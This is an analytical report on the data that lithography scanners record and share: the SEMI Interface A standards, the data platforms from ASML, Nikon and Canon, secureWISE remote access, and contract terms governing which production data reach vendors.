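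Clients can also overload the machine's interface computer by running too many plans at once, which can reduce the number of wafers the machine processes. Cimetrix's *SEMI E134* explains that the machine can then warn its clients and disable some plans, or stop data collection entirely. Leading chipmakers have asked for 1,000 to 2,000 parameters from some process chambers at 5 to 20 readings a second, with a total approaching 50,000 values a second for the whole interface. At that rate, a machine that finished a wafer every twelve seconds would send about 600,000 values per wafer. But "chamber" suggests etching or deposition machines, and fabs may have different requirements for scanners.

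### Common names across machines

E120 and E125 leave vendors so much freedom that two could describe similar machines quite differently. A fab would then have to rewrite the example plan for each vendor's machine. The industry consortium SEMATECH pushed for a solution, and the resulting standard was approved in July 2012, according to Cimetrix's *SEMI E164*.

E164 specifies how a machine should present the GEM300 standards through Interface A, including the exact names of events, parameters and states. It also requires the machine to apply E90 wafer tracking to every location that can hold a wafer. If the track and the scanner both comply, a client could follow a wafer through them using the same event names.

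The names do not extend to dose or focus, because the GEM300 standards do not cover them. SEMI has started to organise data for particular processes under another standard, E190. In May 2026, SEMI's North American committee passed an expansion of the etching categories, and work on deposition and ion implantation had also been approved. The committee's record for that meeting lists no similar work on lithography. For now, a program that compares focus errors from Nikon and ASML scanners would probably need to translate each maker's data separately.

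### How the two interfaces compare

| | SECS/GEM | Interface A |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Control the machine and report its work | Collect data |
| Clients | Usually one host | Several independent programs |
| Commands to the machine | Start and stop jobs, transfer recipes, change settings | None; clients can only manage data collection |
| Detail | Typically one reading a second; events follow wafers and recipes | Ten readings a second for most data, and more for critical parameters |
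| Finding the data | Mainly through the vendor's manual | Through descriptions stored on the machine |
| Access control | No proof of identity in E37 | Sessions and access lists; certificates if the fab uses HTTPS |

Interface A carries no commands, so a fab can more safely give more people access to it. A badly written data collection plan could slow the scanner but could not load the wrong recipe. Because Interface A is a separate channel, engineers can also change a plan in minutes without altering the host connection that runs production.

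Interface A serves only clients that the fab authorises. Cimetrix lists chipmakers, equipment suppliers and third parties as possible clients, and notes that suppliers can write client programs to gather diagnostic data. A vendor's program would still need permission to open a session, rights to the data and a network route to the scanner. If the vendor's engineers are outside the fab, the fab has to arrange a remote connection separately. A product sheet that lists Interface A is evidence that the fab can collect detailed data, but not that the vendor receives them. A strict access list does not prove that the vendor receives no data, because it may have other ways to get them from the machine.

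### Frozen versions

SEMI revises each of these standards separately, and a client and a machine that follow different revisions may not be able to communicate fully. The industry therefore agrees on "freezes", sets of specific revisions that everyone can build to while SEMI keeps revising the standards. Freeze 1 dates from 2005 and Freeze 2 from 2010. Freeze 2 added the comparison of a parameter with a value in a trace, and a way for a client to get the addresses of a machine's services from the machine. A fab may have machines on both freezes, so its software often has to support both.

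The first two freezes use SOAP, a web protocol that sends messages as XML text. XML is easy to read but bulky. For example, a count of 24 exposed wafers could be written as `<WafersExposed>24</WafersExposed>`, which takes 33 characters. In 2019, Skvortsova and Fuchigami, of SEMI and the software company PEER Group, set out a plan for Freeze 3 to replace this with Protocol Buffers, a compact binary format, sent using gRPC and HTTP/2. Protocol Buffers can encode the same number and identify its field in two bytes. They leave out the field's name, so, as with a GEM report, anyone who intercepts a message needs the definitions to interpret it.

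PDF Solutions' *Why EDA Freeze 3 is Important to Fabs and Equipment Suppliers* also lists support for high-frequency cached data collection. If this lets a machine store fast readings and send them later in a block, it could suit scanners well, because their most interesting errors last only milliseconds.

SEMI's revision history for E134 shows that recent work has gone into the Protocol Buffers version of the standard, which SEMI first published in October 2022 and had revised four times by December 2025. The SOAP version has not changed since April 2014.

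The best-case publication date for Freeze 3 slipped from mid-2026 (Rubow, *North America Information & Control Committee Fall 2025 Update*, 2025) to late 2026 by February (PDF Solutions, *North America Information & Control Committee Winter 2026 Update*, 2026).

The main obstacle is E164, which Freeze 3 has to include. SEMI's *Information & Control NA TC Chapter Meeting Summary and Minutes* (2025) records that a revision failed in October 2025 because it contradicted itself. One passage made the subordinate standards optional for machines, and another required them in some cases. A replacement failed in February 2026, and a reworked version failed in May. PDF Solutions writes that the main difficulty is completing the parts that cover GEM300 functions. The committee authorised another attempt for the August and September vote, with the result due for review in October.

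The core standards are further along. In May the committee passed a revision of E120, E125, E132 and E134, subject to a second vote on some technical changes. Some companies started work before the final version. Agileo Automation, a software company, for example, tested its Freeze 3 product at SEMI's meetings in November 2024. In July 2026, SEMI began work on problems that members had found while implementing the standards, including conflicting rules in E125 about how a machine should list its parameters.

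Fabs still rely on Freeze 2. In a release published by SEMI, Agileo describes it as widely used, and Silicon Semiconductor's *Why the global semiconductor industry needs SEMI EDA standards* calls it a proven standard for current production. Both sources have an interest in promoting the standards, but the slow progress of Freeze 3 supports their claims. A scanner installed today is much more likely to use SOAP than Protocol Buffers.

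### Which scanners have it

The clearest evidence comes from Nikon Precision, which lists an option called the Data Acquisition System that collects machine information and follows the Interface A standards. The option is available for seven of Nikon's eight immersion scanners, from the S620D to the S636E, but not for the S610C. The one-sentence entry does not specify which version ("freeze") of the standards the option follows or which parameters it collects, so it does not show whether a fab can obtain dose and focus errors for each field.

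The option may help explain why Nikon lists its shot-flagging software only for older dry scanners. On the immersion machines, a fab might instead collect the error values through the Data Acquisition System and apply its own limits. This is a guess, but it fits the purpose of Interface A.

ASML's public material is less specific. Its job advertisement *Interoperability Test Engineer* describes extensive software interfaces on TWINSCAN scanners that carry machine, lot and diagnostics data to customers' automation systems. It adds that customers keep asking for more data on these interfaces, and that an unintended change in a new software release would halt a customer's production. The advertisement is good evidence that fabs receive detailed data from ASML scanners, but it does not name Interface A.

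A stronger indirect argument that scanners support Interface A comes from Cimetrix, which wrote in 2020 that the interface was available on every type of equipment required for the most advanced manufacturing processes. Those processes need EUV scanners, so if the statement is literally true, ASML's EUV machines must support Interface A. Cimetrix sells Interface A software and may have been generalising, but by then chipmakers had been including the standards in their purchase specifications for 300 mm equipment for years. As with GEM, they are unlikely to have exempted scanners.

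The evidence for Canon is weakest. Canon's *Service for Semiconductor Lithography Equipment* describes support software, Lithography Plus, that can exchange data with process control systems and coordinate with manufacturing management systems. These connections could use Interface A, GEM or Canon's own protocol. The argument from the most advanced processes is also weaker for Canon's machines, which would print only the coarser layers in such fabs.

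## What data systems do ASML, Nikon and Canon supply with their scanners?

The standard interfaces carry only the data that a vendor chooses to offer through them. Each vendor also sells its own software for collecting and analysing scanner data. This software can probably access more of what the scanner records, because the same company designed both. A vendor's database in the fab may therefore hold a more complete record of the exposures than the host does. How useful it is for checking production depends on what the software collects, where the server is, what it computes and how long it keeps the data.

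### How much data do ASML's machines produce?

ASML states that its machines and their metrology systems produce several terabytes of data every day, but does not specify whether this means one machine, one fab or every ASML machine in the world. If one scanner and its metrology tools produced three terabytes in a day, while the scanner made 7,080 wafer passes, there would be about 424 megabytes per pass and 4.4 megabytes per field, which is enough for detailed sensor readings. If 5,000 machines working at the same rate produced three terabytes between them, there would be less than one kilobyte per field, which is enough for a summary of the dose, focus and stage errors but not for the readings behind them.

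The figure more likely describes a single machine or a small group. In explaining why faults are hard to diagnose, ASML (2026) refers to "systems that generate terabytes of data", which would be odd if each machine produced only a few hundred megabytes a day. If so, the standard interfaces carry only a small part of the total. The highest rate that chipmakers have asked Interface A to support is 50,000 values a second. At eight bytes per value, that is about 35 gigabytes a day, or roughly 1% of three terabytes.

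The terabyte figure is a poor guide to the size of the scanner's own records, because much of the volume may come from the metrology tools. ASML writes that its metrology systems alone generate terabytes. In SEMI's *What's next for smarter, more connected electronics manufacturing*, from around 2018, ASML's Neal Callan expected inspection with multiple electron beams to raise data rates from megabytes to gigabytes per second. One gigabyte per second is 86 terabytes a day. Most of these data would presumably be images of the printed pattern, which are far more sensitive than a log because they show part of the design.

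### ASML's computing platform

ASML currently handles these data with its virtual computing platform (VCP). ASML says in its annual report that VCP brings together all the data from lithography and metrology systems, but the report does not list the data, and "all" may be marketing language.

The company's job advertisements are more specific. ASML's *IT engineer* advertises a job keeping VCP running at customers' sites, on the customers' own networks. ASML's *D&E*, for a software manager in Taiwan, describes software that collects data from scanners and measurement devices inside the fab. The advertisement names Kafka, a program for moving large streams of data, and Hadoop and HBase, which store very large datasets across many computers. A company would be unlikely to choose such tools for data it meant to delete within hours, but neither the advertisements nor the annual report gives a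 retention period.

VCP runs the correction loop between metrology and the scanner. According to the annual report, ASML's process control software analyses metrology and inspection data and calculates corrections for each exposure. ASML's *Server Administrator* states that diagnostics also run on VCP, and that ASML's administrators install, maintain and upgrade it. The server may therefore be in the fab but maintained by ASML's staff. Another Taiwanese advertisement, also titled *D&E*, gives the expected uptime as 99.99%, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. A fab would need that uptime for a system that production depends on, but hardly for an archive that engineers consult occasionally.

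ASML's *Test Engineer Digital Platform* lists TSMC, Samsung and Intel among the chipmakers that use VCP's applications. These companies make most of the world's advanced logic chips, so VCP is probably in many of the fabs that matter most for AI. Smaller fabs with older ASML machines may not have it.

### Using scanner data to decide where to inspect

ASML uses scanner data to guide electron-beam inspection, which can show very small defects but is slow. ASML's eP5 inspection tool has pixels as small as 1 nanometre and takes images of 12,000 by 12,000 pixels, so at the smallest pixel size each image covers a square 12 micrometres wide. Covering one field of 26 by 33 millimetres would take almost six million images, so the fab has to choose which areas to inspect.

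Callan said that ASML was using the scanner's focus, alignment and levelling data to choose where to inspect the wafer. It combined these data with a computer model that finds the features in the design with the least tolerance for error. Suppose the model predicts that a certain type of contact hole will fail if focus is off by more than 20 nanometres, and the scanner recorded a focus error of 25 nanometres at one such hole. The inspection tool can then go straight to that hole.

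ASML's *HMI eP5* lists a similar function as an option. The function uses data from TWINSCAN scanners, YieldStar and the eP5 itself, as well as from computer models and other companies' equipment. ASML's *Measuring accuracy* describes software that then uses the findings to adjust the scanner so that the same defects do not recur.

Software that uses ASML's scanner data to choose where to inspect a wafer must receive values for particular positions on it, because an average focus error for the lot would be useless for choosing a spot. This is some of the best public evidence of how detailed the scanner data are. The fab may not keep these values for long, since it needs them only until it has inspected the wafer.

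### Fault diagnosis, a recent patent and the missing formats

In early pilots with the French company Mistral AI, ASML also used AI models to find the causes of faults from its error logs and service records. The models identified certain errors more than 70% faster than engineers and just as accurately. ASML does not say how many cases there were, which parts of the machine were involved, or whether the models ran in the fab or at ASML.

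*Method of monitoring an exposure process*, a patent application that ASML filed in January 2025 (WO 2025/180728), describes a way to choose the reference structure that a machine uses to monitor its exposures. According to the abstract in IPqwery's listing of the company's patents, *ASML Holding N.V*, the machine also gathers data on a second structure that it is not using for monitoring. It compares the two sets of data and decides whether to switch. The reference structures might be marks like those on the plate beside the wafer, which could wear or become dirty, but the abstract does not specify this.

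The method requires the machine to obtain performance data on its own references. A history of such data would help people judge how far to trust the scanner's measurements. But the abstract does not mention logs, storage or sending data out of the machine, so the application is weak evidence about any of these.

Few public sources describe ASML's log and report formats. The company says its "off-machine" software covers calibration, diagnostics, evaluation and automation, but doesn't explain what the files look like. The lot and event tables in Liu's thesis are the closest substitute. Any description might also go out of date quickly, since slides by ASML (2022) on product testing mention one software patch every quarter.

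### The laser's own record

A DUV scanner's laser can keep a second record of the exposures. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary, makes such lasers and sells a program, SmartPulse, that collects their data. Cacouris and Seong, both of Cymer, describe a measuring unit built into the company's 193-nanometre lasers. The lasers already measured energy, wavelength and bandwidth (the spread of wavelengths in the light). The new unit also measures the beam's direction, divergence and polarisation, and takes images of the beam.

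SmartPulse then summarises the readings, matches them to wafer exposures, and filters out the scanner's calibration pulses. The fab can send the results to its fault-detection system. Photonics Online (2015) reports field-to-field resolution.

The filtering removes one obstacle to estimating wafer counts from laser pulses. If SmartPulse keeps a summary for each field, an analyst could compare the number of summaries with the scanner's shot counter. A fab that altered one record would then have to alter the other to match. The laser's record would probably be less useful than the scanner's for identifying the product, because a laser does not need a reticle name and lot names do not appear in the published descriptions.

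Cymer designed the software for quality control. In a field trial, the unit detected that one laser's beam had shifted vertically beyond the allowed limit after engineers replaced a module. Without the unit, the engineers would have had only their removable service instruments, which do not sit in exactly the same position each time.

Cymer also has a commercial reason to measure how much its lasers are used. According to Photonics Online, chipmakers on its OnPulse service plan have costs that scale directly with wafer production. Cymer and each chipmaker must therefore agree on some measure of use for billing, perhaps the number of pulses, although the article does not name it.

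Nikon's scanners also use lasers from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary. Nikon Precision lists one version of a bandwidth control function for Cymer lasers and another for "Giga", presumably Cymer's Japanese competitor Gigaphoton. Cymer's software could therefore be recording exposures on a Nikon machine.

### Nikon's management software

Nikon's most complete published system is the Litho Turnkey Solution. *Total lithography system based on a new application software platform* (Kono, Masaki and colleagues, 2015) describes its development status and explains that Nikon needed it because fabs wanted to tune the scanner separately for each layer, which meant handling many settings at once. Some of these settings are in sub-recipes, separate files of exposure conditions that accompany the main recipe.

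The system runs on a program called the Plug and Play Manager (PPM), which lets engineers manage recipes, sub-recipes, tuning parameters and measurement results in one place. PPM also connects to the metrology tools and the fab's host. It automatically receives measurements from the tools, calculates corrections and sends them to the scanners. Applications for improving line width and overlay run on the same platform.

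PPM is therefore similar in purpose to ASML's VCP, but its public description is much less detailed. Kono and colleagues' summary does not list the scanner data that PPM collects, give a volume or state how long the system keeps the results. The server is probably in the fab, since it has to exchange data with the host and the metrology tools. Nikon Precision's list of options for immersion scanners does not mention Litho Turnkey Solution or PPM by name, but it does include Parameter Manager, which maintains recipe files and system parameters and controls a simulator that calculates dose and focus adjustments. Parameter Manager may be a related product, but the list does not connect it to the other two.

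If a fab changed a sub-recipe between two lots, both could have the same recipe name in the log but different dose or focus corrections. Nikon Precision lists a function that checks whether a sub-recipe suits the scanner and whether the file is the right version. To know what the fab ordered, an auditor would want the log to include the sub-recipe's version or a copy of the file.

### Nikon's offline programs

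Nikon also sells offline programs, such as the Overlay Evaluation Program (OLEV), which lets engineers optimise alignment on a PC away from the scanner. They presumably load mark positions that the scanner has already measured and try different ways of fitting them. For example, if four marks on a wafer show shifts of 3.0, 3.2, 2.8 and 9.0 nanometres, the average is 4.5. If the engineer suspects the fourth mark is damaged and leaves it out, the average falls to 3.0. The scanner can keep exposing wafers while the engineer tests this, and later lots can use the better settings.

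Nikon Precision offers OLEV for all its immersion scanners and the dry scanners it lists, in kits of one, five or ten licence keys. A fab that buys ten keys may well have alignment data on several engineers' PCs, and a data retention rule for the main server would not necessarily cover those copies.

The Reticle Elasticity Evaluation Software, RECELA, deals with reticle heating. A reticle absorbs some of the exposure light, so it warms and expands as the scanner exposes a batch of wafers. Reticles are usually made of fused silica, which expands by about 0.5 parts per million per degree Celsius. A pattern 104 mm wide would grow by about 10 nanometres if it warmed by 0.2 degrees. The lens reduces this to 2.6 nanometres on the wafer, which is more than the overlay error of a good immersion scanner.

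RECELA calculates the settings a scanner needs to compensate for this expansion and can send them to each scanner over the network. The settings may be specific to a reticle, because they depend on how much light it transmits and on the exposure conditions. They might therefore reveal a little about the pattern, such as whether it is mostly clear or opaque, but far too little to reconstruct a chip.

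Other programs on the list work with groups of scanners. OPE Optimizer combines the customer's test-pattern data with adjustments to the scanners, so that different machines print a pattern the same way. Remote Control Station reproduces a scanner's control panel on a PC, where an operator can run exposures, handle errors and reset the machine. One system can serve up to 100 scanners. The list does not indicate whether the PC can be outside the fab, or whether the scanner's log distinguishes commands sent from the PC from those entered at the machine.

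These programs, the shot-flagging software and the Interface A option all show that Nikon's scanners produce data in a form other computers can use. Nikon's public documents do not give a retention period for any of these data.

### Canon, from stored data to Lithography Plus

In the mid-2000s, when the industry was moving to the 65-nanometre generation of chips, Canon was developing the Equipment Engineering Support Program (EESP), which collected and stored large volumes of detailed data from its lithography machines during production. Canon studied how well the system worked in chipmakers' factories, where it used focus residuals to analyse how much the machines' performance varied. It then tried to use the results to improve the machines. Canon aimed to feed such findings into the fab's process control, fault detection and list of maintenance work.

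Canon's summary of the study gives no figures for the improvement, but it shows that Canon was collecting focus error data during normal production about two decades ago.

By 2021, Canon was applying machine learning to its logs. The pandemic had made it hard for engineers to travel, so Sugiyama and colleagues wanted machines to recover from more faults without a visit. They were developing models to detect or predict abnormal behaviour, with an automatic recovery procedure for each kind. They were also developing models to automate fault tree analysis, in which an engineer traces a failure back through its possible causes. An alignment failure, for example, might come from a damaged mark, a badly placed wafer or a faulty sensor, each of which has its own causes. The project also covered virtual metrology and simulations of machine performance. Its published summary does not report the models'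 accuracy.

Canon launched Lithography Plus in September 2022 (Canon, 2022). It has many of the functions described in the 2021 study, including fault detection, automatic recovery and simulations of accuracy, so it probably grew out of that work, although Canon does not say so. A dashboard shows the condition of all the lithography machines at a site, along with maintenance results and the causes of stoppages. When the software cannot restart a machine automatically, it gives the operator instructions. It can also simulate changes that might raise throughput, and adjust recipe settings for alignment and line width.

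Unlike ASML and Nikon, Canon publishes the basic architecture of its data system. According to Canon's *Lithography Plus*, Canon installs the database servers and the application servers. Each database server handles up to 10 machines, and each application server handles up to 10 database servers, so one application server can cover up to 100 machines. A fab's engineers view the data in a web browser on their own PCs.

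Canon does not specify where the servers are. They are probably in the fab, because the optional remote service requires a separate secure network between the customer and Canon's service office. In September 2022, the system supported only two models, a 248-nanometre scanner and an i-line stepper. Canon's other machines might use different software.

Lithography Plus's standard retention period is three months, which is long enough to investigate a recent fault or plan maintenance. But turning a bare wafer into finished chips can take up to six months, according to ASML's annual report, so Lithography Plus could delete the data on a chip's first layers before the fab had finished the chip. An inspector who visited once a year and relied on this database would find only about a quarter of the year's records.

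The word "standard" suggests that customers can arrange a different period. A fab could also copy the data before the system deletes them, and the machine and the MES may have their own retention periods. An agreement that relied on these records would need to specify how long the fab must keep them and in which system, or have inspectors collect copies at least every three months.

### The three vendors compared

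The table covers each vendor's data products, including some that may run separately from its main system. "Not documented" means that the public documents discussed here don't include the information, not that the data don't exist. For example, ASML's retention period is undocumented, although VCP clearly stores data, and Canon's file format is undocumented, although its software has to read the files.

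| | ASML | Nikon | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main system | Virtual computing platform (VCP) | Litho Turnkey Solution, run through PPM | Lithography Plus |
| Scanner data that the vendor's software uses | Focus, alignment, levelling; error logs | Recipes, sub-recipes and tuning parameters; dose, focus and synchronisation errors on some older scanners | Machine status, maintenance results and causes of stoppages; focus residuals in the earlier EESP |
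| Location of the server | Customer's site, on the customer's network | Not documented; probably the fab | Not documented; probably the fab |
| What the software computes | Corrections for each exposure, places to inspect, causes of faults | Corrections for line width, overlay and reticle heating | Faults and recovery steps, simulations of throughput and accuracy, recipe settings |
| Volume of data | Several terabytes a day, including metrology; number of machines unclear | Not documented | Not documented |
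| Machines per server | Not documented | Not documented for PPM | 10 per database server; 100 per application server |
| Retention period | Not documented | Not documented | Three months as standard |
| Format of log files | Not documented by ASML; a thesis shows parts of two tables | Not documented | Not documented |

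## Which data stay in the fab, and which reach the vendor?

ASML connects to its machines in customers' fabs through secureWISE, a private network now owned by PDF Solutions. *A World-Wide-Secure-Web* (Gerhardt, 2025) reports that ASML has used secureWISE since 2005 and that the network supports all of ASML's equipment. Gerhardt, a system engineer at ASML, presented these slides at a PDF Solutions conference in December 2025. SEMI's biography of another ASML engineer, *Jurgen Zijlstra*, gives a similar date. Zijlstra began looking for a remote connection in 1999 and introduced secureWISE to customers in 2005 or 2006.

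The slides are good evidence of how data can travel from a scanner to ASML, because they come from ASML and list the methods it uses. They are weaker evidence of which data a particular fab sends. A contract can help, but it shows only what the fab has agreed to allow. Knowing what a vendor receives requires an example of the vendor using the data, and such examples are much rarer.

### From the scanner to ASML

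A file from a scanner has to pass at least three firewalls to reach ASML. Swanson (2025) shows the layout in *secureWISE & Cybersecurity in Semi*. The scanner is on an isolated production network inside the fab. The first firewall separates this network from a buffer zone, where the fab keeps a secureWISE server. The second separates the buffer zone from serviceNET, a private worldwide network that nobody can reach from the public internet. The third protects the vendor's own network.

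Gerhardt's diagram of the same path includes the abbreviations SSEE and CDL. SSEE is the Scheduler Server Enterprise Edition, according to Swanson, and it transfers files automatically at set times or after certain events. The slides do not spell out CDL.

ASML uses four kinds of access over this path. The table combines Gerhardt's list of uses with the restrictions that Swanson describes.

| Access | What ASML does with it | How the fab can restrict it |
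|---|---|---|
| File transfer | Downloads files on request or on a schedule | Allow or block particular directories and files |
| Web pages on the machine | Reads them on request; monitors performance automatically | Limit access to a predefined set of pages |
| The machine's screen | Views it, or controls the machine after an operator approves | Allow, deny, or require approval at the machine |
| Commands | Sends authorised commands to the machine | Limit them to a predefined list, mostly for diagnosis and status checks |

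The scheduled downloads matter most to anyone interested in production, because they can build up a continuous record. A scheduled job can copy every log the machine writes, while an engineer who views a screen during a fault sees only a few minutes of the machine's work. PDF Solutions' *Secure Remote Access to Semiconductor Equipment* lists collecting log files "daily from all tools worldwide" as a benefit of the scheduler for equipment makers. This describes what the product can do, but Gerhardt does not specify how often ASML's jobs run or which files they copy.

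ASML's *Customer Connectivity Architect*, a job advertisement, describes transferring software updates and system performance metrics to and from customers, managing machines remotely, and chatting with operators. Gerhardt says that the volume of machine data has tripled in ten years, or grown about 12% a year, and that ASML both creates and accesses more of it.

### How the fab controls the connection

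The fab administers the server and decides which teams or individuals can use each kind of access. For example, it could let ASML's laser specialists download laser logs but not view the scanner's screen. Approval at the machine is optional in secureWISE, so a fab could allow remote control without it, although Gerhardt lists approval as a condition of ASML's remote control.

Software scans every file for viruses in a staging area on the server before passing it on. The server also logs who transferred which file and when. Abegglen (2025), in *Secure Remote Connectivity in Semiconductor*, adds that the server can record and replay whole sessions, so a fab could check afterwards what a remote engineer saw on the screen. PDF Solutions' *secureWISE Balancing Security and Access in Semiconductor Manufacturing* describes two layers of encryption, one for the network and another between its endpoints.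 According to the same document, secureWISE's own staff update the server's software. The fab therefore controls the permissions but has to trust another company with the server that enforces them.

These controls are fairly coarse. The file permissions that Swanson lists apply to directories and files, not to columns within a file. Suppose a fab lets ASML download exposure logs, and the log for LOT48213 contains the lot name, the reticle name RX7-M2-B and an alignment alarm. ASML needs the alarm to diagnose the fault, but it would receive both names as well. To withhold the names, the fab would need ASML to write the alarms to a separate file, or would have to remove the names with other software before the transfer. An engineer viewing the screen likewise sees whatever the scanner displays.

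Swanson also describes a possible link between the secureWISE server and the MES that would let the fab allow or refuse remote access depending on what the machine is doing. For example, the fab could block remote control while a lot is running. Swanson's diagram lists monitoring wafer starts, the number of wafers a fab begins to process, among the uses of a connected business planning system. It is not clear who would see these figures, and there is no evidence that a scanner vendor uses this function. However, the diagram does show that a service network can carry production totals from the MES as well as the machine's own records.

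SEMI's cybersecurity standards protect the machines at the fab's end of the link. According to SEMI, E187 dates from January 2022 and covers operating systems, network security, protection of the machine's computers, and security monitoring. SEMI published it together with E188, which is meant to keep malware out when a fab installs a machine. E191 requires the supplier to report basic details of each computer's operating system. Fuchigami and Dunne explain in *New SEMI Cybersecurity Standards Address the Challenges of Diverse Computing Devices* that the host can request these details through SECS-II. This helps a fab find computers that no longer receive security updates, a common problem with machines that run for decades. None of the three standards determines which production data a vendor may receive.

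### How many fabs use the network?

Almost all the figures for secureWISE come from its owner, which has a commercial interest in making it look universal and safe. PDF Solutions (2025) announced in February that it would buy secureWISE for $130 million. It said the network was in over 190 fabs and connected over 100 equipment makers, and claimed that over 90% of the world's 300 mm fabs had it. By December, Abegglen gave the total as more than 300 manufacturing locations. PDF Solutions' *Addressing Semiconductor Cybersecurity Challenges Through Industry Standards and Secure Frameworks* later described these locations as over 300 fabs.

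These figures don't establish that the network grew by more than half in ten months, because "manufacturing locations" may include plants that package chips, and PDF Solutions does not explain how it counts them. Even by the lower figure, secureWISE is a very common link between fabs and vendors, and Gerhardt's slides confirm that the largest scanner maker uses it.

A fab with a secureWISE server does not have to connect all its machines. Swanson gives the example of an American chipmaker with over 550 connected machines across six fabs, an average of about 92 per fab, which may well be only some of the machines there. Abegglen complains that people in the industry still believe remote access is unsafe, forbidden by security policy, or only for "a few privileged" equipment makers. As a salesman, Abegglen has reason to exaggerate this resistance, but is unlikely to have invented it. ASML is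 probably one of the privileged suppliers, since a fab loses so much when a scanner stops. Some customers are becoming more open to remote access. Abegglen reports that Intel is making secureWISE its standard worldwide, and PDF Solutions' *Intel* introduces a talk by an Intel director on using it for encrypted remote sessions.

The volume of traffic gives a rough limit on the level of detail that ASML could have been receiving. PDF Solutions put the total for all equipment makers at "multiple petabytes" a year. Suppose this means five petabytes, and suppose ASML accounted for all of it and had 5,000 machines connected:

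5,000,000 GB / (365 days × 5,000 machines) ≈ 2.7 GB per machine per day

For a scanner making 7,080 wafer passes a day with 96 fields each, that is about 4 kilobytes per field, enough to summarize each field but not for detailed sensor readings. ASML's actual share must be smaller, because it is one of more than 100 equipment makers on the network.

However, Abegglen describes the total data transferred as "exabyte-scale". An exabyte is a thousand petabytes, which would take 200 years to transfer at five petabytes a year, and the network is only about twenty years old. Either the traffic is much larger than the announcement suggested, or one of the two figures is imprecise. If the network carried an exabyte in twenty years, the average would be 50 petabytes a year and the limit per field would be ten times higher.

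### Nikon's and Canon's connections

Nikon (2009) is old, but it gives a more detailed account of what the company's engineers do with customers' data. It describes three systems. Multi-User Remote Connectivity (MRC) lets Nikon's staff read a machine's log files, install software and, if necessary, operate the machine remotely. Remote Equipment Monitoring (REM) is on Nikon's network and receives data from customers' sites. The Lithography Equipment Engineering System (LEES) is a product for the fab, which keeps the data in a database of its own.

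In one case, engineers saw on a LEES dashboard that a scanner's measurements of wafer rotation had become unstable. The first wafer of each lot differed from the rest. They traced the fault to the prealigner, the unit that roughly positions a wafer before the precise measurement. Nikon's service engineers then began watching for the same pattern on other machines of that model connected to REM or LEES. This required alignment results for individual wafers and their order in the lot.

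They also watched one older model for a loading-robot error that came before a hardware failure. Repairing the faulty part in advance was cheaper than replacing the whole unit after it failed, which would have cost about $20,000. Both REM and LEES could show how a fab used its machines over a day or a week. Nikon also used them to find errors that pointed to a problem with a customer's recipe.

Customers in the United States and Europe with a service contract could get MRC and REM at no extra charge, but they had to set up the network on their side. Nikon could also use another company's connection if a customer preferred. Nikon had access to usage and alignment data in 2009. The systems have probably changed a good deal since then, but Nikon is unlikely to have accepted less data from its newer machines unless customers became stricter.

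Canon's published account is shorter. During support calls, the optional remote service in Lithography Plus shares a machine's status with Canon's engineers over a secure network connected to Canon's service office. Canon's *Remote services support increased production of semiconductor devices in the IoT era* also describes sharing "system status" but does not define the term, which could mean anything from a list of current alarms to the whole dashboard, including stoppages and throughput.

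### Engineers on site and files for a fault

A fab can refuse every remote connection and still give the vendor a great deal of information. ASML says it has around 10,000 customer support employees, and Nikon's *Support and Training* describes field engineers throughout the world. An engineer who repairs a scanner may need to read its event log, run test wafers and look at recent lots, and learns about the fab's production in doing so, even if no file leaves the building.

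secureWISE also lets an engineer at a machine connect to the vendor's network to look up documents or order parts. If a fault is difficult, the fab may copy the relevant log and give it to the vendor. The fab can first choose which lots to include and remove names, which gives it more control than a scheduled download of whole files. Abegglen lists USB drives and email attachments among the riskier alternatives to secureWISE, which suggests that fabs and vendors do exchange files this way. Such a transfer would not appear in the secureWISE server's audit log, so an audit of the network connection alone could miss it.

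The idea of keeping all data inside the fab is old. Around 2001, the consortium International SEMATECH was promoting "e-diagnostics", which it defined as the ability of a supplier's support team to access a machine from outside the factory (history in Semiconductor Digest's *The sudden surge and interest in wafer fab e-Diagnostics*). Chipmakers worried about sending proprietary data over the internet. An old trade article on I-Connect007 argued that the safest system would diagnose faults inside the factory and send no sensitive data out. ASML's computing platform partly fits this design because it analyses scanner data at the customer's site, but the results can leave the fab even if the underlying data stay.

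Fabs accept these risks because downtime is expensive. SEMI (2026), a position paper written mainly for equipment makers, estimates that an idle production line loses about 50 euros a second. At that rate, a remote engineer who got the line running four hours earlier would save the fab 720,000 euros. ASML's estimate for a stopped machine, thousands of euros a minute, is of the same order. Both estimates come from companies that sell equipment or service, but a connection would be worthwhile even if it saved the fab only a fraction of these amounts.

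### What a contract allows

Contracts for scanners are usually private, but ASML's *Price Quotation* (2019) for a refurbished PAS 5500 stepper is public because the American company Akoustis filed it with the US securities regulator. It includes ASML's standard terms of sale at the time.

In the warranty section, the customer agrees to let ASML collect data from the machine remotely and automatically. The data may include "tool and process parameters", environmental conditions and connections with other equipment. This wording is broad enough to cover dose and focus settings, and probably the exposure log, but the terms do not mention lots, wafers or reticles.

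ASML may use the data only for purposes listed in the terms, which include maintenance and repair, analysis of faults or poor performance, tuning, recommendations to the customer, and development of new features. The last purpose allows ASML to apply what it learns from one customer's data to products it sells to others. ASML must treat the data as the customer's confidential information, but the terms do not specify who owns the data.

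ASML's permission to collect data lasts for as long as the customer owns or operates the machine. Akoustis's standard warranty lasted six months, with a 180-day extension, while SEMI puts the working life of chipmaking equipment at 15 to 30 years. ASML could therefore have the right to collect data for decades after its warranty obligations ended. The customer also promises service staff "prompt, full and free access" to the equipment and the premises, but that promise is a condition of the warranty.

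A separate non-disclosure agreement, which is not public, sets out how ASML must protect the data. The quotation caps each side's liability at the price of the goods or services concerned, but the cap does not apply to liability under the non-disclosure agreement, so a leak could cost ASML more than the price of the stepper. The permitted uses do not include helping a government or an inspector count wafers, so ASML would presumably need the customer's consent or a legal order to do that under these terms.

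ASML calls these its standard terms, so other customers have probably received similar ones. But the parties can agree otherwise in writing, and TSMC and Samsung have much more bargaining power than a small company buying an old stepper. SEMI describes equipment sales as long-term agreements that the parties often settle years before delivery. The largest chipmakers could well have negotiated narrower rights for ASML, or broader ones in return for better service. Akoustis had agreed to let ASML collect data from its machine, but somebody still had to build the connection, and the contract does not show that ASML ever collected any.

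The vendor can also withhold data from the fab. SEMI's E190 standard distinguishes shareable data, which the fab can read through the machine's interfaces, from nonshareable data, which it can't. According to Wang, Liu and colleagues in *Equipment Data is Valuable Only When it is Accessible*, the supplier agrees with each customer which data belong in each group. Nonshareable data can include the supplier's intellectual property and readings that appear only on a screen. A scanner might therefore record details of its lens or laser that ASML's engineers can read but the fab cannot, and an inspector could not get those details from the fab.

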